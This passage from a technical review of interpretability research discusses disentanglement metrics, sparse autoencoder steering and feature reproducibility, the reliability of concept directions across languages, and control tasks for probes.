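| Code | MCC | Disentanglement | Completeness | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s, t) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (s + 0.6t, 0.8t) | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

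The MCC of the second code is high because 0.8t correlates perfectly with t, and s + 0.6t has a correlation of 0.86 with s. Disentanglement is low because we use the second coordinate both to predict t and to cancel t from the first coordinate when predicting s.

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA. They found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

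### Sentences with four labelled concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, built known concepts into text. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences by random choices and labels each sentence for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, has the values active, present, positive and science. The training set has 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. The researchers could correlate two values, such as science and positive sentiment, in the training set by repeating sentences that have both. All concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test set.

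They ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. ReLU autoencoders encourage sparsity with a penalty, Top-K autoencoders keep only the k largest features for each input, and SpADE autoencoders make weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from differences between pairs of activations and provably recover concepts under the conditions described earlier. For comparison, they used logistic-regression probes, the raw activations, an untrained autoencoder, and public autoencoders trained on large collections of natural text.

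Before scoring the autoencoders, Mueller and colleagues checked that the model represented the concepts. Linear probes identified each value almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the values of other concepts. An autoencoder's low MCC therefore can't be explained by the lack of a linear representation in the model.

On MCC, the probes clearly beat every autoencoder until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. Top-K and sparse shift autoencoders were generally the best of the unsupervised methods. Autoencoders trained on natural text did about as well as those trained on the grammar, so a researcher may not need data designed around the concepts. Mueller and colleagues conclude that someone who already knows which concepts to look for should use a supervised method.

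The scores of the probes and SpADE stayed level up to a correlation of 0.5 between concepts in the training data, and those of sparse shift autoencoders stayed level up to a correlation of 1. The researchers attribute the second result to the theory behind sparse shift autoencoders, although the theorem does not cover concepts that always change together.

The DCI scores help explain why the autoencoders' MCC was not higher. For every design, disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high but completeness was low. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. To estimate how many, Mueller and colleagues trained probes limited to k features. For most designs, performance improved little beyond about ten features, but for ReLU autoencoders it was still improving at 50, possibly because these were hardly sparse. On Pythia, more than 40%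 of their features were active on a typical input. MCC counts only one feature per concept, so it underestimates the quality of a code that needs ten.

### Steering one feature

High disentanglement suggests that changing a feature should change only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues expected this, and predicted that if steering failed, it would be because a single feature had too little effect on its concept.

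To test the prediction, they set the feature most correlated with each concept value to five times its highest activation on the training data. They converted the features back into an activation, added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and ran the rest of the model. They then used probes at the last layer to measure how far the log odds of every concept value had moved.

Two ratios summarise the results. Selectivity is the size of a feature's effect on its target, divided by the summed sizes of its effects on the values of all other concepts. Independence is the effect of a value's own feature on that value, divided by the summed effects of other concepts' features on the same value. Neither ratio has an upper limit. The table gives the mean and, in parentheses, the best single case.

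| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
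| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every mean is below 1, so on average the unintended effects together exceed the intended one. How bad this is depends on the number of other values. A domain feature has seven: two for voice, two for tense and three for sentiment. If it moved all of them as far as its target, its selectivity would be 1/7, or 0.14. At 0.29, each of the seven moves about half as far as the target on average, and at 0.84 about a sixth as far. Steering raised the target in all cases, so the features are useful, but the prediction about how steering would fail was wrong.

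Sparse shift autoencoders have the strongest theoretical guarantee, but they have lower mean selectivity than Top-K in all four comparisons. These comparisons aren't quite fair, because Mueller and colleagues trained sparse shift autoencoders on the last layer and the others on a middle layer. In pilot experiments, the other designs tended to do worse at the last layer.

The unintended effects may occur because the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output, as Arad and colleagues found in 2025. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the features that had the largest estimated influence on the output probes. The effects grew, but selectivity fell slightly, so choosing the wrong features can't be the whole explanation.

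Another possible explanation is that a feature's reading and writing directions can differ. The DCI scores depend on when a feature is active, which the autoencoder's encoder determines. Steering adds the feature's decoder vector, which the scores don't measure. A feature can therefore detect tense perfectly even if its decoder vector also points partly along sentiment.

### Additive effects are not selective effects

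Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once, at five strengths, and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two would differ if the features interacted, but the sum predicted the joint effect with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00 across all designs, models and correlations. The joint effect of two features can thus be predictable from their separate effects even when each feature disturbs several concepts.

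The running example shows why. As we saw in the first section, steering with the reading direction of s, (1, −0.75), also lowers t. Suppose we next steer with only the reading direction of t, (0, 1.25), and then with both directions at once.

| Vector added to h | Change in s | Change in t |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75) | +1.56 | −0.94 |
| (0, 1.25) | −0.94 | +1.56 |
| Both | +0.62 | +0.62 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, yet each vector alone changes both concepts. Any two vectors would give additive changes here, because s and t are linear functions of h. A vector is selective only if it is at right angles to the reading directions of all other concepts, as a and b are.

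The experiment's design makes additivity almost automatic for sparse shift autoencoders. The decoder is affine, and both the steering and the probe act on the last layer, so little could produce an interaction. The result is more informative for the other designs, where several nonlinear layers lie between the steering and the probe. Additivity there suggests that these layers respond almost linearly to the features, at least on such simple sentences.

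A claim that two concepts occupy separate subspaces does not establish that either can be changed alone, even if their features have been shown not to interact. Testing that requires changing one concept and measuring the other.

The study covers only four categorical concepts, in sentences from a narrow grammar, and two models that are very small by current standards. Its main results are probe readings, not generated text. The probes were accurate on ordinary activations but may be less reliable when a feature is raised to five times its usual maximum. A probe may also register a change in tense that would not appear in the model's writing. The few text samples in the paper mostly look as intended. For example, after "Once upon a time," Gemma wrote about a box of pencils when unsteered and about a girl with a rare genetic disorder when the science feature was raised.

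### How the scores can mislead

The steering results show that good scores don't guarantee selective control. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues show that the scores can also mismeasure the code itself. They constructed codes by hand from known factors instead of training networks, so they knew exactly how entangled each code was, and any misleading result had to come from the score.

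#### Correlated concepts

Consider a code with coordinates s + εt and εs + t, where ε is between 0 and 1 and both concepts have variance 1. If the correlation between s and t is ρ, the MCC is

(1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

For ε = 0.5, the score is 0.89 when ρ = 0, 0.94 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9. The code is equally entangled in all three cases, but the score rises because a mixture of s and t becomes harder to distinguish from either one as they become more alike. The score also approaches 1 as ρ approaches −1, and is lowest at ρ = −ε.

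In their simulations, correlation raised the MCC of an entangled code to as much as 0.97. With ten factors, the disentanglement score fell almost to zero for any code that was more than slightly entangled, so it couldn't distinguish a code that contained every factor in linear form from one that contained nothing. The correlation did not affect R².

The ρ in the formula is the correlation in the data used for scoring. Mueller and colleagues scored their codes on uncorrelated test sentences, so this problem does not affect their MCC results. It would affect a study that trained and tested on the same natural text.

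#### Lost concepts

Suppose a code keeps one of ten independent factors and loses the other nine. When a code has fewer coordinates than factors, Joshi and colleagues average MCC only over matched pairs, so MCC is 1 here. R² is about 0.1, which correctly reflects the loss. Joshi and colleagues prove that disentanglement and completeness also approach 1 as the sample grows. This is because no coordinate is important for a lost factor, so lost factors have no weight in either average.

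Their simulations do not fully agree with the proof. They describe perfect disentanglement with nine of ten factors lost, but also a test in which the score fell steadily as factors were lost. The way importance is computed may explain the difference. If the importances for each concept must sum to 1, as in Mueller and colleagues' version, a lost concept keeps its full weight, and chance patterns spread that weight over many coordinates, which lowers the score. Informativeness reveals the loss in either version, so one should never report disentanglement without it.

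A code can omit a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it. In the electrical circuit from the first section, voltage is the product of current and resistance, so a code with current and resistance needs no separate coordinate for voltage. None of the scores accounted for this, but R² and disentanglement did account for redundancy when the redundant factor was a function of only one other factor.

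#### More coordinates than concepts

Sparse autoencoders have thousands of features, but researchers usually test only a few concepts. Joshi and colleagues varied the ratio of coordinates to factors and found errors in both directions.

If a code represents an angle by its sine and cosine, the pair determines the angle, but neither coordinate alone matches it. MCC was about 0.85 for such a code. Spreading each factor over ten coordinates lowered MCC to about 0.65, although the code still determined every factor and mixed none of them. Mueller and colleagues found a similar spread in autoencoders, where a concept needs about ten features.

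The disentanglement score can instead be too high. For a code in which every coordinate was a linear mixture of all the factors, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. This raises doubts about the high disentanglement of the autoencoders. However, Mueller and colleagues found lower disentanglement in the raw activations, which also have far more coordinates than there are concepts. The number of coordinates is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though the autoencoders had even more coordinates than the raw activations.

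#### Random codes

A code of random numbers has no relation to any concept, but its MCC is not zero. In a sample of n inputs, the correlation between a random coordinate and a concept varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. MCC picks the best of m coordinates for each concept, and the largest of m such correlations is about

√(2 ln m / n).

For 16,000 features, the formula gives 0.14 with 1,000 inputs and 0.44 with 100. The number of concepts hardly matters. In very small samples, Joshi and colleagues observed scores well above the formula's values, for example 0.83 where it gives 0.48.

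They advise distrusting MCC whenever m is more than a tenth of n. By the formula, this rule is too strict for large codes. With 16,000 features and 1,000 inputs, the ratio is 160 times the limit, yet the expected score is only 0.14. It is safer to compute the score of a random code of the same size and report it next to the real score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks whole benchmarks in a similar way, by comparing trained autoencoders with versions whose weights are random or shuffled, and with a perfect one built from the true features.

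Another remedy is to choose the best coordinate on one set of inputs and compute the correlation on another. A coordinate that matched by luck will usually not match again. Mueller and colleagues chose features on the training sentences and scored them on the test sentences, which removes most of the inflation. R² also has little inflation because it measures predictions on new inputs.

### Sparse shift autoencoders on other data

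Joshi and colleagues introduced sparse shift autoencoders and tested them on word pairs and on existing datasets of prompts and biographies. Some sets contain word pairs that differ only in language or only in gender, while others contain pairs that differ in either or both. One set combines English-to-French and English-to-German translations. The table gives MCC on Gemma-2-2B. GemmaScope is a public set of sparse autoencoders trained on a large text collection.

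| Data | Sparse shift | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Language and gender | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| French and German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Sparse shift autoencoders score highest on the word pairs, with the largest lead on the correlated French and German data, as the theory would suggest. On the last three datasets, probes trained with labels do much better. The lead is also less clear on Pythia-70M, where a public autoencoder nearly matched the sparse shift autoencoder on the French and German data (0.70 vs. 0.71) and did better on sycophancy (0.49 vs. 0.43).

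Each set of word pairs has only about 100 to 200 samples. The autoencoders had as many coordinates as the model's activations (2,304 for Gemma-2-2B). If the same pairs were used for both matching and scoring, a random code of this size would score about 0.28 to 0.39. Chance alone can't produce a score of 0.9, but it makes small differences between methods hard to interpret, especially when the methods have different numbers of features.

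To test the writing direction, Joshi and colleagues also compared each decoder vector with the true change in activation on held-out pairs that differ in a single concept. Methods with a higher MCC generally had decoder vectors closer to the true change. But when the researchers gave the autoencoder more coordinates than there were varying concepts, MCC on the word pairs fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, while the decoder vectors moved closer to the true change. They conclude that MCC alone is not enough to compare methods.

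### Choosing a score

Each score supports a different claim about a code, and only under certain conditions.

| Claim | Suitable measure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The code contains the concepts in linear form | Linear R² on new inputs | Suitable even if concepts are correlated |
| Each concept has a coordinate of its own | MCC | Uncorrelated test data, separate data for matching, a random code for comparison |
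| Each feature responds to one concept | DCI disentanglement | Informativeness alongside it, and a comparison with an entangled code of similar size |
| Each concept depends on one feature | DCI completeness, or the number of features a sparse probe needs | Informativeness alongside it |
| A decoder vector is the concept's writing direction | Cosine with the true change in activation | Known directions, or pairs that differ in one concept |
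| Steering a feature changes only its concept | Selectivity | Measured effects on many other concepts |

Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, R² and disentanglement all reliable if the code has as many coordinates as there are concepts and the concepts are independent. For sparse autoencoders, which almost never meet the first condition, they recommend reporting several scores and comparing them with those of a code that has one coordinate per concept.

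## Retraining models and re-estimating directions

The theorems about shared representations apply to perfectly optimised networks, which no real training run produces. Researchers can instead repeat a procedure and check whether they get the same result. They can retrain the whole network from a new random seed, retrain only the sparse autoencoder that extracts features from it, or re-estimate a single concept's direction from new examples.

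If the directions found by retraining or re-estimating agree, the data and the procedure probably determine them, which is what statistical identifiability requires. But the shared direction may still not represent the intended concept. If directions from two networks disagree, the networks may represent the concept differently, whereas two estimates from one network can disagree merely because of the examples or the fitting procedure.

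### Whole networks

Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem in 2020 by training pairs of networks and computing the mean canonical correlation between their last layers. On a synthetic task with 18 classes and two-dimensional activations, the correlation reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 to recognise which patch from the bottom half of an image belongs with a given patch from the top half. Pairs of these networks became more linearly similar with more training, more data, and wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

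For language models, they compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were, which fits a theorem that covers only the last layer. But the models differ in width and depth as well as random seed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. Canonical correlation also ignores lengths and angles.

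Nelson and colleagues measured the remaining disagreement. They took pairs of independently trained networks, recorded both networks' activations for the same inputs, and fitted the map that best takes one set to the other. The table gives the average distance between a mapped activation and its counterpart, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two activations. For the ICA column, they ran ICA on each network's activations separately and then matched only the order and signs of the coordinates. A masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct hidden parts of its input.

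| Networks | Order and signs only | Rigid map | Linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language model) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The best linear map removes about 80% of the masked autoencoders' error but only 40% of Pythia's, even though Pythia's last layer is the one with an exact linear guarantee. Nelson and colleagues call the language model's linear alignment excellent. That seems generous, because the remaining error is 13% of the largest distance and most activations are much closer together than the largest distance. They also fitted and scored the maps on the same data, so the error on new inputs is probably larger. A score for two unrelated networks would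 make the numbers easier to interpret.

For Pythia, the rigid map achieves almost four fifths of the linear map's improvement, so the two runs seem to share lengths and angles too, which the linear theorem does not guarantee. ICA does less well, closing 25% of the gap between simple reordering and the best rigid map for Pythia, 40% for the image classifier, and 59% and 38% for the masked autoencoders. Its axes are therefore only partly reproducible. These figures are averages over whole activations, so the direction of a particular concept could be much more or less stable.

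In a smaller experiment, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits and controlled how much the decoder could distort distances. As their theorem predicts, the two autoencoders in each pair agreed more closely when the decoder distorted distances less, but they also reconstructed the digits less accurately.

### When a sparse code is unique

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary elements and the code z has at most k non-zero entries. For this decomposition to be reproducible, the data must determine the dictionary, and the dictionary and activation together must determine the code.

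The running example shows that a code may not be unique. The dictionary elements are a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (0, 1). The activation (1.6, 0.8) equals both a + b and 1.6a + 0.8c. Both codes use two elements, so they are equally sparse. If only one element can be active at a time, the ambiguity disappears, because no two elements are parallel.

The spark condition generalises this observation. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) defines a dictionary as satisfying the condition at sparsity k if two different codes, each with at most k non-zero entries, never give the same activation. Two such codes differ in at most 2k entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of 2k dictionary elements is linearly independent. A large dictionary has too many of these sets to check in practice.

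Low overlap between elements is easier to check. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two unit-length elements. If (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, every set of 2k elements is linearly independent and the spark condition holds. But this test is very strict. With k = 40, μ must be below 0.013, while two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. A random dictionary would therefore fail the test, although any 80 of its elements are almost surely linearly independent.

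Independence alone isn't enough when reconstruction is imperfect, because two quite different codes may give nearly the same activation. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore use the restricted isometry property, which requires

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every sufficiently sparse z. If δ is small, codes that are far apart give activations that are far apart.

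The dictionary is also identifiable under suitable conditions. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about two dictionaries of m elements that both satisfy the spark condition. If both dictionaries exactly reproduce a suitable set of k·C(m, k)² activations with k-sparse codes, they must be equal up to order and scale. Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from m. The set contains 940,800 activations for 16 elements with k = 3, and about 10³⁶³ for 16,384 elements with k = 64. Fewer may be enough, but no real dataset comes close to satisfying the theorem as stated.

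Song and colleagues argue that Top-K autoencoders nevertheless train towards its conditions. If the encoder recovers every k-sparse code z from the activation Dz, then any two k-sparse codes with Dz = Dz′ must be equal, because the encoder receives the same input for both. The spark condition follows. The argument requires perfect reconstruction, which autoencoders do not achieve on language-model activations.

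### How many features recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two Top-K autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different initial weights. They matched features one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosines were at least 0.7 (an angle of at most 46 degrees). Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30% of their features.

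Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Features without a counterpart were often easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but the feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the same feature would appear in a second run.

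Song and colleagues are more optimistic and want consistency between runs to become a standard criterion for judging autoencoders. Without it, researchers have to reinterpret the features after each run, and others may be unable to replicate their findings. They propose measuring consistency by the average absolute cosine between dictionary elements after one-to-one matching, a version of MCC. On synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, Top-K autoencoders scored 0.97 against the true features, compared with 0.63 for ReLU autoencoders. Agreement between runs closely tracked agreement with the true features. On language-model activations, Top-K autoencoders scored 0.80 between runs.

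An average of 0.80 is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's results. If 60% of features had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of features would still fail the 0.7 test. However, the studies disagree about which design is more stable, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU autoencoders. Song and colleagues gave the Top-K autoencoders the true number of active features in the synthetic experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

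### Unstable features in a stable subspace

In a much larger test, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 Top-K autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one autoencoder, the study counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs. Another 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%.

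The unstable features matter less to the network and were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing a set of stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases. More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

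When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, but automatic descriptions of features could still score well. So stability reflects something the network has learned, which a high-scoring description alone does not show.

If a feature from one autoencoder is missing from a second, the second may have failed to learn it, or may represent the same region of activation space with different vectors. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces that the unstable features span in different runs. The main directions of one run's subspace captured another run's unstable features almost as well as that other run's own main directions did.

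They reproduced the effect with artificial activations in 32 dimensions. Eighty true features pointed in generic directions, while another 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails as soon as two features can be active together, and uniqueness is no longer guaranteed.

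In GPT-2, however, the shared region is large. The effective rank of the unstable features, a measure of how many dimensions they fill, was 59 to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. Part of this difference may arise because there are only a fifth as many unstable features. A reproducible subspace of more than 450 dimensions narrows down a concept's location very little. Gerasimov and colleagues also note that their synthetic model demonstrates a possible mechanism but does not prove that this mechanism accounts for every unstable feature.

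Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite this result as a reason to look for what stays constant at a higher level than single features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend reporting stability across seeds and treating an autoencoder's features as one valid decomposition among several.

### Attempts to remove the ambiguity

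One remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 most reproducible ones to initialise a new autoencoder. After brief training, the new autoencoder explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires training several autoencoders to obtain one, and the brief training made some features less reproducible.

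*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* changes the autoencoder itself. Nelson and colleagues prove that even a perfectly reproducible dictionary does not guarantee reproducible codes, since for some dictionaries a second encoder can reconstruct equally well while activating different features. They make three changes:

- Features can take negative values, so the dictionary no longer needs separate elements for opposite directions.
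- A penalty encourages the restricted isometry property for the combinations of features that occur in the data, because checking all combinations is infeasible.
- The encoder refines its code over five steps instead of computing it in one, because a single step is often too simple to find the best sparse code.

They prove that two autoencoders learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and signs, if both satisfy this relaxed isometry property, reconstruct well, and use sufficiently varied combinations of features. The remaining differences vanish as the reconstruction error approaches zero.

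The table shows the results as each change was added to the previous ones. Dictionary agreement is the average absolute cosine between matched elements. Code agreement is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. Each autoencoder had 4,096 features, with 40 active at a time.

| Version | Dictionary, synthetic | Code, synthetic | Dictionary, Pythia-160M | Code, Pythia-160M |
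|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative values | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the full version is almost perfectly reproducible. On Pythia, allowing negative values raises the number of shared active features from about 23 to 31 of the 40, but the full version lowers it to about 22. The full version also has the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so better reconstruction does not lead to better agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimisation. The pattern is similar for DINOv2, an image model, where the full version again has the least reproducible codes.

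The penalty seems to improve the dictionary. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a sparse code directly, the penalty raised code agreement on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472. But greater consistency did not make known concepts easier to find. All four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a benchmark that probes for specified concepts using a few features.

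Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for a quantity that does not depend on the choice of coordinates, instead of trying to identify individual features. They treat successive layers as steps in time and choose a set of functions of the activation. They then fit a matrix A that predicts the functions' values at one layer from their values at the previous layer, with a separate term for what attention brings in from other tokens. An invertible change of coordinates T replaces A with TAT⁻¹, which changes the matrix's entries and eigenvectors but not its eigenvalues (its spectrum).

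Under the paper's assumptions, the error in the estimated spectrum shrinks in proportion to 1/√M for M samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the measured exponent was −0.506, close to the predicted −0.5. A penalty added to sparse autoencoders favors features whose next-layer values can be predicted from the current ones. At the same level of sparsity, this penalty reduced the difference between spectra estimated from two halves of the data by 41%.

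The eigenvectors still change with the coordinates, so a spectrum does not locate a concept. Dhor and Chen tested the associated components on a task where the model must work out who receives something in a sentence. The components predicted the effects of deleting parts of the activation better than random directions did, but worse than principal components. Their criterion for whether two models share a spectrum classified two copies of one architecture, trained from different seeds, as distinct. Either retraining changes the spectrum or the criterion is too strict. Dhor and Chen describe the spectrum as a fingerprint of the model, not a readable decomposition.

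### One direction, fresh examples

Most users of probes and steering vectors work with a single trained network and a direction estimated from a few dozen examples. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, tested whether different examples would give the same direction. Native speakers of English, Hausa and Yoruba wrote 100 pairs of messages per language, covering 25 topics. Each pair had one pleased and one annoyed message about the same topic.

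The researchers chose a layer using ten of the topics and divided the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight. They computed a difference-in-means vector from each group and took the cosine between the two vectors. The split-half agreement is the average of this cosine over 100 random divisions. They also trained a linear probe on the first ten topics and tested it on the other fifteen. The table gives agreement, then probe accuracy, both for the last token's activation at the same layer. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

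| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 / 0.983 | 0.703 / 0.767 | 0.101 / 0.625 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 / 1.000 | 0.762 / 0.808 | 0.399 / 0.683 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 / 0.992 | 0.598 / 0.808 | 0.185 / 0.625 |
| AfroLlama V1 | 0.737 / 0.967 | 0.589 / 0.867 | 0.329 / 0.742 |

Agreement and accuracy both fall from English to Hausa to Yoruba, but higher accuracy does not always come with higher agreement. In Hausa, AfroLlama has the highest accuracy and the lowest agreement. In Yoruba, the probe on Gemma 4 E2B predicts sentiment better than chance, yet the vectors estimated from the two halves of the data are almost perpendicular. This can happen because activations have far more dimensions than there are examples, so many different weight vectors can separate the two groups.

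A network can have a sentiment direction even when split-half agreement is low. If the errors in the two halves are independent, a standard formula from psychological testing estimates the reliability of a vector computed from all the examples as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the split-half agreement. The square root of this reliability is the vector's expected cosine with the direction that unlimited examples would give. For Gemma 4 E2B, the expected cosine is 0.96 in English and 0.43 in Yoruba, where it corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees. By the same reasoning, matching the English agreement would take about 1,500 Yoruba pairs in each half instead of 30. This estimate is very rough because the confidence interval for the Yoruba agreement includes zero, and Said and colleagues caution that the formula's assumptions may not hold for activations.

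It is unclear why the languages differ. The models split Yoruba words into more tokens than English words, but they have probably also seen much less Yoruba in training. The results also depend on which topics are used for layer selection and which for testing. Across 20 such splits, the Yoruba agreement for Gemma 4 E2B ranged from −0.117 to 0.275, although English ranked above Hausa and Hausa above Yoruba whenever all three results were available.

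Probe weights were less reproducible than difference-in-means vectors in all 23 comparisons. For English on Gemma 4 E2B, the agreement was 0.52 for probe weights and 0.86 for difference-in-means vectors. One likely reason is that probe weights also have to cancel the influence of other concepts, so they depend on more properties of the sample. The comparison somewhat favors difference-in-means vectors, because Said and colleagues chose the layers based on how stable those vectors were.

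High split-half agreement can also be misleading. Said and colleagues estimated a direction that separates long messages from short ones, and excluded layers where its absolute cosine with the sentiment direction was 0.15 or more. When they averaged activations over all tokens of the Yoruba messages, no layer of AfroLlama passed this check. Without it, they would have selected a layer with a split-half agreement of 0.943, higher than any value in the table. At that layer, the sentiment direction had a cosine of 0.997 with the length direction, so the directions estimated from both halves of the data almost certainly reflected message length.

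## Evidence from decoding and erasing a concept

A network may not use a direction in its computation, even if every training run reproduces that direction. A probe cannot show whether the network uses it, but researchers can delete the concept's supposed location, then check whether the concept is still predictable and whether the model behaves differently.

### What a successful probe establishes

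If a probe predicts a concept on new inputs, we can conclude only that the activations and the concept are statistically related in those data. A layer that copied the input text would contain every concept the text determines, and a flexible enough probe with enough labels could learn to predict all of them. High accuracy may therefore reflect what the probe learned from its labels and be weak evidence of how the network organises its activations.

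Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which it kept in every sentence. They reasoned that a probe could solve this task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

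| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one does nearly as well on random labels. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive, because the probe may or may not have relied on the intended property.

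*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption in control tasks that activations do not encode the random labels. Each label is a fixed function of the word, and most activations encode the word. A probe can therefore do well on the control task by using the information about the word that the activation contains.

A control is more informative if it targets a specific shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict whether an inserted reasoning state will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could base its predictions on position alone. To test for this, they trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so position alone cannot explain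 the real probes' success.

### Deleting what a probe finds

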